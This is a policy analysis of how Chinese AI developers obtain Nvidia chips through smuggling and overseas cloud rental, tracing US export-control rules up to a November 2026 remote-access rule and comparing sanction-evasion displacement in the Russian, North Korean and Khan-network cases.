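Chips with the same H100e total can differ considerably in what they are useful for. Measured in H100e, nearly half of the licensed purchases are H20s, which are slow at training. Domestic chips have a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large models. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training.

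Excluding domestic chips, the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, ChinaTalk's median estimates put the computing power suitable for training frontier models at about 1.7 million H100e. Remote access supplies about 60% of this and smuggling 27%, so halving remote access would remove about 30% and halving smuggling about 13%. Remote access is still a little over twice as large as smuggling, but both channels account for a larger share of this computing power than of the total.

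Training a large model also takes thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them. Rented chips often come in clusters of this size. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips (about 38,000 H100e), according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Many sellers of smuggled chips deal in dozens or a few hundred at a time, and a buyer who combined several lots would have to keep the cluster running without Nvidia's help. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations concern tens of thousands of chips each, so some smuggled chips may well be in large clusters.

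Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so a delay between Shanghai and Johor has little effect. Zakaria thought latency probably did rule out such training, but a reader raised this objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. A company could partly avoid those restrictions by training on public data abroad and doing the work that needs user data at home.

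Access to rented chips is also less secure. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but these do not protect them from a change in American policy. In November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The same month, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the new BIS rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* had already listed drawbacks of renting, such as sharing capacity with other customers and depending on someone else's building schedule.

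### Which developers used which channel

INF Tech's use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia is the best-documented case of renting, and one of the few where both the location and the number of chips are known. But the cluster comes to less than 6,000 H100e, and INF Tech is not one of China's leading developers.

For larger companies, the evidence is weaker but the quantities are much greater. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot quotes an unnamed data-centre executive in Singapore who called such arrangements "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. Alibaba also rented from Megaspeed and, according to press reports that Grunewald cites, lent it money secured by its Malaysian business. Together, this evidence makes a good case that both companies trained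 models abroad, but it doesn't establish how much computing power any particular model took. The Japanese deal shows that Tencent had access to a large cluster, but not which models it trained there.

Much less is known about Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that some companies probably do this but that most prefer to rent in other countries, because Washington can more easily gather intelligence on US soil.

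DeepSeek is the main exception to the pattern of training abroad. It says it trained V3 on H800s. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells, which smugglers had installed in data centres abroad, then dismantled and shipped to China in parts. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. Repeated allegations from officials deserve some weight, but nobody has published a document or a count of chips that would settle the matter.

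The allegations against Moonshot are more specific. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also describes a mixture of bought and rented chips. Kratsios presented all this as a breach of the rules, but on the usual reading of the law, renting the chips in Thailand was legal at the time.

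*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes filings in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. The filings surfaced in November and were first reported by Bloomberg. According to Grunewald, the servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the company was renting smuggled chips inside China, and the deal should be counted under smuggling. At the usual eight chips a server, it covers 256 chips, or about 600 H100e. That is less than a third of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3, so it could have supplied only a small part of what a model like Kimi K3 needed.

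Moonshot was also looking to rent chips in Europe that month, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It mainly wanted them for running models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If the various allegations are true, smuggling, remote access and distillation all helped produce Kimi K3, but nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

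## Why remote access stayed unregulated until November 2026

In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS expressed concern that China could use cloud services to undermine the controls, and it asked the public how to respond. It took another three years to adopt a general restriction on remote access. Critics attribute the delay to agencies favouring what they can count, since remote rentals produced no enforcement cases. Other possible explanations, each with different predictions, are that export law was a poor fit for a service that moves no goods, that officials deliberately held back, or that chip companies and the countries that host data centres obstructed a restriction.

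| Explanation | What should have happened before the rule | What should have ended the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies favour what they can count | BIS ignores rentals but welcomes rules that create more smuggling cases | Pressure from people whom the counts do not judge |
| The law dealt with goods | Officials ask Congress for new powers | A new law |
| Officials chose restraint | Officials study rentals, prepare a rule and hold it back | Stronger Chinese AI, or a change in relations with Beijing |
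| Industry and host countries resisted | Drafts stall or shrink after complaints | The opponents lose influence |

The predictions overlap. For example, a draft that Commerce writes and then shelves fits both the restraint and resistance explanations. More than one explanation may be true.

### From the 2009 opinion to the shelved drafts

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it took a similar view of software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export as long as they couldn't download it. The opinion did little to weaken export controls at the time, because selling AI chips to China was not banned. It created a gap in October 2022, when sending an H100 to Shanghai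 began to require a licence but letting someone there use one remotely did not.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against hacking, not on export law, and would mainly have collected information. It would not have applied to a foreign company like Megaspeed that rents out its own chips. Commerce had not completed it when the Biden administration left office a year later.

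The administration's last attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was more ambitious. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. BIS could then have decided which foreign data centres got large clusters and on what terms. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS warned at the same time that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rentals remained unrestricted.

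Dropping the rule also caused confusion about sales. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had since been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS said the licence requirement dated from 2023, but it issued guidance saying so only in May 2026. These were physical shipments that agents could have inspected, prosecuted and counted, so an agency looking for cases would have had good reason to clear up the confusion sooner.

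Meanwhile the White House was promoting exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to "meet global demand for AI" with American hardware, models and software, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The plan also called for stronger enforcement against diversion.

Congress paid more attention to rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but by mid-November the Senate had not. The bill's sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, had argued that "physical export controls" did not stop China from using American technology through the cloud. The bill would extend export law to remote access, whether the data centre is in the United States or abroad, and allow civil and criminal penalties. It would authorise BIS to write rules but not require it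 to.

These votes are hard to reconcile with the critics' theory. Congress is the main audience for BIS's case totals, yet 94% of the House members who voted supported a bill about rentals, which those totals do not include. The totals evidently did not keep members from noticing rentals.

Commerce's handling of its own draft rules is also some evidence against the idea that officials mainly wanted more cases. By August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, the department had shelved several drafts, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. That rule would have given BIS a new kind of violation to prosecute in two countries where it already suspected diversion, so officials with that aim should have been eager to adopt it.

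### The arguments for leaving rentals alone

Tan, whose article appeared six months before the rule, suggests that the gap may have served a strategic purpose. If Chinese developers depend on American chips they don't own, the United States can cut them off quickly in a crisis. But it can do this only once, and doing it early would give China another reason to build up its own chip industry.

This argument weakens as Chinese chips improve, because the threat to cut off American ones loses value. A government that waits for the perfect moment to use that threat may wait too long. Rentals also reduce what Washington can get in return for granting H200 licences, because a company that can rent Blackwells in Johor has less reason to want one. Supporters of controls therefore reversed Tan's account. They thought that even an unused power to restrict rentals would help American negotiators.

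Retaliation was a more immediate worry. In 2025 the United States extended some export restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. Partly in response to this and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. An official who expected a rule on rentals to end the truce could reasonably have thought the rule was not worth the risk.

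Tan also suggests that American intelligence agencies may benefit from rentals. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which might reveal how good Chinese models are. But this is a much stronger reason to let Chinese companies rent from American providers than from a Singaporean company with servers in Malaysia, which Chinese developers probably prefer because American agencies have less access to its data.

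Some sceptics seem to have underestimated the individual rentals, which they thought too small to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to refine a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But DeepSeek trained V3, a leading model at the end of 2024, on 2,048 chips that were each less than half as fast as a Blackwell. Newer models need more, but Tencent's deal in Japan covered 15,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for all rentals was about a million H100e.

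The last group of objections came from companies and host countries. A data centre that has to investigate who owns its customers will have higher costs and probably fewer customers. According to Tan, large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Nvidia said it had already lost the Chinese market because of export controls and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Tan warns that some operators might switch to Chinese chips, though he concedes China had few to spare for export.

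Retaliation and lost sales are plausible reasons for inaction because both were real harms that officials could foresee. Still, Tan infers a strategy from the government's inaction, which could have more ordinary causes. He doesn't cite a memo or an official to show that BIS left rentals alone to keep its leverage.

### Whether BIS already had the power

Tan believes that BIS could have restricted rentals abroad at any time by attaching conditions to chip exports. The Next Web reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals, since its powers concerned the movement of physical goods. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a rental abroad involves two transactions.

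Suppose a Singaporean company buys 5,000 chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Shanghai. BIS has long held that the rental is not an export. But shipping the chips to Malaysia is an export, or a reexport if they come from a third country, and BIS can require a licence for it. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the buyer rents nothing to Chinese developers.

However, BIS can set conditions only as part of a licence. After the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a seller could generally ship advanced chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a licence. BIS therefore had to write a new rule requiring one before it could set any conditions.

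In November 2026 it wrote one without waiting for Congress. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law was in force throughout the period, so a lack of statutory power can't explain why BIS left foreign data centres alone after 2022. (A court could still disagree with BIS about what the act allows.)

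BIS had already tried the method in its January 2026 rule on H200s, which made exporters identify their customers' remote users in countries of concern, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out at the time. When Tan wrote in May that BIS had not historically used its authority over remote access, this was no longer quite true, although the rule covered only chips going to China and Macau.

The law is a much better explanation for the lack of rules on data centres inside the United States. If an American cloud company buys Nvidia chips for a site in Virginia, nothing leaves the country, so BIS has no export to license. According to Tan, the same is true if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Closing that gap probably does require a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

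### The August 2026 review

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House science adviser publicly accused Moonshot over its chips. He had not coordinated the accusation with Commerce, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Next Web summarises. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began a review of how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips abroad.

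The reviewers listed the countries with black markets that supplied smuggled chips to China and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. Renting was legal, so agents could not have built a case from the second list. The review is therefore evidence against the idea that BIS would look only where it could find violations. But it began almost four years after the first chip rule and just after a public embarrassment. Until then, the idea had described the enforcement arm's behaviour well enough.

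The review also showed how hard rentals are to trace. Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia that belonged to Megaspeed, but the two companies had no direct contract. Although the arrangement was legal, Alibaba went through a Singaporean shell company whose parent, a Cayman Islands company, ultimately belonged to Alibaba.

By the end of August, officials had drafted a new rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a cut-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule and reported that officials might share it with industry as early as September. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected it to create more compliance work for cloud providers and data centres in Southeast Asia.

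### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It contains two licence requirements, one based on who uses the chips and the other on where the chips go.

The first applies to advanced chips bound for a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The data centre can be anywhere, including Japan or Norway as well as Malaysia. The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the intended use, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires sellers and data centres to look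 for indirect owners, which should catch an arrangement like Alibaba's if they search thoroughly.

The second requirement covers nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

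The exemption for American companies applies only to the second requirement. The next table shows how the two requirements apply to invented cases, each involving 5,000 H100s.

| Who buys the chips, and what for | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Singaporean company, to rent to a Chinese developer from Malaysia | Yes, under both requirements |
| A Japanese company, to rent to a Chinese developer from Japan | Yes, because of the customer |
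| A Malaysian bank, for its own use in Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company, to serve American customers from Malaysia | No, but the seller must file reports |
| An American cloud company, to rent to a Chinese developer from Malaysia | Yes, because of the customer |
| An American cloud company, to rent to a Chinese developer from Virginia | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the rule's scope, which covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A sale to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS's announcement refers to data centres "in third countries", and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company can therefore probably still rent chips located in the United States.

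BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright.

There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows to its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It may also be hard to enforce, since the same chips can often switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. A provider that relies on this exemption may have to start monitoring what its customers run.

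### How large the threshold is

Computing power counts as significant above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s (95 servers with eight chips each) or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's cluster would have been seven or eight times the limit.

A company that stayed just below the limit could still have trained a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which 760 H100s would supply in about 3,700 hours, or five months. The largest models of 2026, however, need far more chip-hours.

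The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Without the provision on linked centres, a provider could have rented the same customer 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and suggests that the industry consider commenting on this part of the rule.

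The limit's effect also depends on whose use counts towards it. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to companies from the listed countries, which suggests that a data centre should add up the use of all its Chinese customers. Wiley Rein describes power provided to "an entity". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 700 H100s in one building, their combined use is more than nine times the limit, but no single start-up reaches it.

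### Chips that data centres already had

Export rules are hardest to apply to chips that were exported years ago. For these, BIS relies on the concept of an in-country transfer, which in export law includes a change in how an item is used or who uses it, even if the item stays where it is. If a data centre in Johor stops serving local banks and starts renting the same servers to a Chinese developer on a large scale, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and the data centre needs a licence even if its operator had no part in the original export.

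A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers has made no such change. The rule gives it 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it fails to do so, it will "face future export restrictions". This threat to withhold the next generation of chips is milder than the fines and prison terms for an ordinary violation. The wording may mean that BIS was unsure how far its authority extended over chips already in place. A data centre that wants to keep buying from Nvidia will probably comply anyway.

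The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes restrictions on remote access as a move from blocking shipments to managing how much computing power others accumulate and how they use it. That is a fair description of the aim, but the legal method is still to control shipments, so the rule covers a server in Johor more easily than one in Virginia.

### Who wrote the rule, and how others reacted

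The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Agencies don't usually attribute their rules to other bodies. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

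The host countries reacted mildly in public. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Malaysia had said a few days earlier that it welcomed data centres but would not let itself be used to get around export controls. Malaysia was already investigating whether chips had left the country. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Both governments had reasons to avoid a quarrel, since the rule threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

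Lawyers for the industry were more critical. Morrison Foerster questioned BIS's account of earlier rentals and suggested that clients consider objecting, directly or through trade associations. The rule is already in force, but BIS can still revise it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### Kimi K3 and the Megaspeed affair

Much of the coverage, including CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), linked the rule to events of the previous week. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. According to Johnson, reports said she had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under pressure.

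The rule can't have originated with the affair, because a draft already existed in August. Wiley Rein calls the final version "long-awaited", and officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in a week. The release of Kimi K3 more likely revived the effort, since the review and the reports of a draft both came within weeks of it. Some officials had already wanted to restrict rentals for years.

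The Megaspeed affair more likely affected when the rule came out and who controlled it. Until November, Commerce had been able to shelve drafts that others in the government wanted. After the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed Commerce for acting too late, the department could not easily delay another draft. This is an inference from the order of events, but it would explain the strange press release.

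Asked about the dispute between the two departments, President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back the restrictions earlier to avoid a "blow up" with China. This is the most direct public evidence that restraint toward China explains the delay, but Trump was guessing at someone else's motives and talking about exports to one company. He issued the rule on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so by then either the wish to avoid trouble had weakened or he wanted something to bargain with. Case-by-case licensing would suit bargaining. Rhodium Group describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and expects a middle path.

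The timing fits the industry explanation as well. The rule came out while Nvidia, its most powerful opponent, was dealing with a scandal under an interim chief executive. The company reinstated Huang a week later. The exemptions for American buyers and for recommender systems are typical of the concessions lobbying produces, but officials might have included both without lobbying. The five-country requirement also went ahead, although Nvidia and the host countries had much to lose from it.

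Restraint and resistance together best explain the period from May 2025 to November 2026, when the government dropped one rule, shelved others and promoted exports. The public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered, because fear of Beijing's reaction and fear of lost sales would both have led Commerce to shelve a draft. Before 2025, the record looks more like slow progress under an old legal opinion. The Biden administration asked for comments, proposed customer checks and then finished a worldwide rule a week before it left office.

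Counting violations explains less of this history than the critics suggest. Their theory correctly predicts that the pressure would come from outside BIS, but a feud between two cabinet secretaries would also account for that. The theory does not explain why Commerce shelved a rule against smuggling. At most, BIS's enforcement staff had no reason of their own to press for a rule on rentals because of the counts, so the decision fell to people who had other reasons to avoid one.

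## What happens to other channels when one is policed

When BIS seizes a smuggled shipment or refuses a licence for a rented cluster, the developer that wanted the chips will look for chips elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity from a policed channel to another. A seizure reduces a buyer's supply only by the amount the buyer can't replace, so the meaning of a case count depends largely on displacement.

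### The replacement rate

The net effect of a seizure or a refusal is

amount blocked × (1 − *r*)

where *r*, the replacement rate, is the share of the loss that buyers make good through other channels. Suppose agents stop a shipment of 10,000 H100e. At a replacement rate of 20%, buyers find 2,000 H100e elsewhere and end up 8,000 short. At 90%, they find 9,000 and end up only 1,000 short. Each seizure adds one to the case count, but the first does eight times as much.

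The rate can exceed 100% if buyers looking for alternatives find better suppliers than the ones they lost. It can also fall below zero if a seizure frightens other suppliers into refusing orders that enforcement agents had not targeted.

The replacement rate also depends on which other channels are open. Until November 2026, a commercial developer that lost a smuggled shipment could lawfully rent similar chips in Malaysia, so its replacement rate may well have been high. An army that won't use a foreign data centre has fewer alternatives, so the same seizure would hurt it more.

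Because buyers can switch between channels, policing two together can reduce supply by more than the combined effect of policing each alone. Suppose that smuggling and renting each supply 10,000 H100e, and that buyers can replace 80% of a loss in one by using more of the other. Closing one channel would reduce total supply by 2,000 H100e, while closing both would remove all 20,000, provided there is no third channel.

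BIS can often work out how much it has blocked, but it can't observe *r* without data on every other channel. Researchers have come closest to having such data for Russia.

### Russian imports since 2022

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combined Russian customs records up to the end of 2023 with a list of the products that each of 35 countries had banned. Because the countries banned different products at different times, the paper could compare imports of a product from a country that had banned it with imports of the same product from a country that had not.

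Banned trade fell by 62% relative to trade that was still allowed. Russia's imports of the same products from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by about 150%, almost entirely because traders there forwarded goods made elsewhere. But those countries had sold Russia much less of these products before the war, so the rise did not replace all the lost trade. Total imports of the sanctioned products fell by 27%, and the researchers conclude that rerouting and substitution made up for about half of the loss.

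Despite that average, they found no reduction in the imports that mattered most, the critical components that go directly into weapons. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports similar findings. It calculates a "compensation rate", essentially *r*, for each product by comparing import volumes in 2021 and 2023. The rate was at least 100% for 37% of sanctioned products and for 73% of strategic ones, meaning goods that Russia uses in weapons or needs to make weapons. However, a third of unsanctioned products also passed 100%, so Russian importers must have had other reasons to change suppliers too.

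*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) is more positive about the controls. It followed 50 types of war-critical goods and found that the value of Russia's imports fell by more than half for an extended period. Integrated circuits were especially hard to replace. Russia bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands in 2021, and Hong Kong, now its largest source, has barely made up for even the Dutch supplies. Bearings and optical parts were easier to replace because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold Russia far more of them.

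Yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), citing earlier work from the institute behind the tracker, said that imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. Gaps in the data may explain some of the difference. Complete Russian customs records are not available after 2023, so Risinger and colleagues used other countries' reported exports to Russia. The United Arab Emirates does not report these by product, and other countries have reasons to hide their sales. The tracker therefore misses some of the replacement trade, as Risinger and colleagues acknowledge, and probably overstates the fall.

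Official claims can go wrong in the same way. In late 2022 the Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had dropped by nearly 70%, but The Moscow Times (2022) relayed a Reuters review of customs records that found the declared value of semiconductor imports had "risen sharply". Both could be partly right, because higher prices can raise the value of imports even when the quantity falls. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* found that the value of Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips rose while their total weight fell slightly.

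Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of strategic goods rose by 122%. They attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to suppliers taking larger profits. Neither they nor Egorov and colleagues found a difference in price rises between sanctioned products as a whole and other products. The extra cost seems to have fallen mostly on the goods the Russian military wanted most.

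Replacement also took time, with deliveries from friendly countries rising noticeably only about four months after a ban. Russian firms that had relied on the banned goods lost about 14% of their revenue, or about 20% in science and technology, and had not recovered by the end of 2023. So these firms suffered lasting damage even with a replacement rate of about one half.

Everyday chips were much easier to get. TechSpot reported that Russian shops were well stocked with Intel and AMD processors in 2025, at fairly stable prices. A Russian executive said delivery papers often leave out the word "processor", which would keep these chips out of the import statistics. AI servers are probably harder to replace, since far fewer companies make and sell them.

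### Who fills the gap

The political scientist Bryan Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises his analysis of nearly a hundred American sanctions cases between 1950 and 2002. When even one country sharply increased its trade with the target after sanctions began, the sanctions became 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to do this. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early writes that private companies looking for profit do most of the trading, though their governments may protect them.

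One of his examples shows how fast trade can move. In 2012, sanctions kept Iran out of the international banking system, so it used the money from its gas sales to Turkey to buy gold. Turkey's gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After bad publicity, the traders switched to Dubai, and Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Travellers could lawfully bring in up to 50 kilograms each, so couriers flew to Dubai with gold in their hand luggage. The traders could switch within weeks because Dubai had been helping Iran get around sanctions for about thirty years.

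Some of the places where Chinese developers rent chips fit Early's description. Japan, where Tencent rents 15,000 chips, is a close American ally, and Singapore is an established trading hub. But Early counts sanctions as successful when they achieve their political objective, so his 30% is not a replacement rate and is little help in estimating how many chips a buyer could recover.

North Korea responded to sanctions by finding better intermediaries. John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT interviewed defectors who had worked for the state trading companies that buy goods for the regime, including parts for its weapons programmes. Their study, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc*, concluded that sanctions had failed to deny North Korea these materials and had in some ways improved its ability to buy them.

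They described the process at the Brookings Institution (2016). Sanctions made it riskier to deal with North Korea, so Chinese middlemen demanded higher commissions. These attracted more capable companies, which could finance the deal themselves and hire other firms to handle transport. North Korea then paid most of the price on delivery, so there was no suspicious upfront payment to notice. Its buyers also moved to China with their families and got to know the market. Walsh complained that governments counted passing a sanctions resolution as success, which he compared to judging a medicine by the number of prescriptions.

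Jonathan Pollack, the discussant at the event, pointed out that the study relied on a small number of interviews from 2014, and he asked whether there was a limit to the commissions North Korea could pay. C4ADS (2017) was also more hopeful, calling North Korea's overseas procurement system "centralized, limited, and vulnerable". It found that only 5,233 Chinese companies had traded with the country between 2013 and 2016. Park agreed that there were few North Korean buyers, and thought expelling one would gain time because a successor would have to learn the market.

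Enforcement sometimes reduces trade that it does not target. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work* (Early and Peterson, 2022) examined penalties that the US Treasury imposed for sanctions violations between 2003 and 2015, and found that American trade with sanctioned countries fell afterwards. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, by the same researchers, found that trade between sanctioned countries and third countries also fell, even when the penalised company came from neither of the two trading countries. These are correlations in reported trade, which would miss goods that traders had begun to hide, but if third countries had fully taken over the lost American trade, their own trade with sanctioned countries would have risen.

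India's sales of electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras to Russia grew from an average of at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, according to Risinger and colleagues. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face penalties, and by September the sales had fallen to $7 million.

This threat worked because banks need access to the American financial system. BIS's threat to cut data centres off from future chips could work the same way, but it would hardly deter a shell company set up for a single deal.

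### The seizure on the BBC China

In October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China was sailing from Dubai to Libya with centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. American and British officials had it diverted to Italy, where inspectors removed the parts. The interdiction had unusually impressive results. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

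But by then the network had delivered a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency later established that Libya had received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997, and drawings for a nuclear weapon a few years later. Iran had received parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. One container on the BBC China got past the inspectors and reached Libya in March 2004.

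The seizure's effect differed from buyer to buyer. Libya didn't replace the lost parts, because it stopped trying to build a bomb. But it had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States seven months before the seizure, so losing the parts was at most one of its reasons for stopping. Iran and North Korea already had centrifuge designs and sample machines, and both went on to build more. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

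Breaking up Khan's network presumably made such equipment harder to buy, but Dubai, the network's hub, remained a centre for other trade that evaded sanctions on Iran.

### Smuggling and renting after the H20 ban

The clearest chance to observe displacement between AI chip channels came in 2025, when the United States stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and relented in July. During those months smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth, which fits Park and Walsh's idea that higher profits attract more capable middlemen.

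Before the ban, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e. If those imports were spread over about a year, three months of them came to 55,000 H100e and cost $4.5 billion. The reported smuggling equals 80% of that computing power but only 22% of its cost, which gives a rough idea of how much of the lost supply it could have replaced. The percentages differ so much because H100e doesn't count the H20's fast memory, which buyers also paid for.

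Neither percentage is a real replacement rate, because smugglers would have brought in some of these chips without the ban and presumably brought in others that journalists never heard about.

Epoch AI's annual estimates also show growth, from 159,000 H100e smuggled in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips grew by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from newer, more powerful chips. Epoch AI thinks the tighter controls explain part of the growth. But it allowed for larger sellers during the ban because of the same Financial Times report, so its estimate does not independently confirm that the ban increased smuggling.

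Demand for smuggled chips seems to have dropped when the United States lifted its ban on H20 sales to China, as we would expect from displacement. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling increased again.

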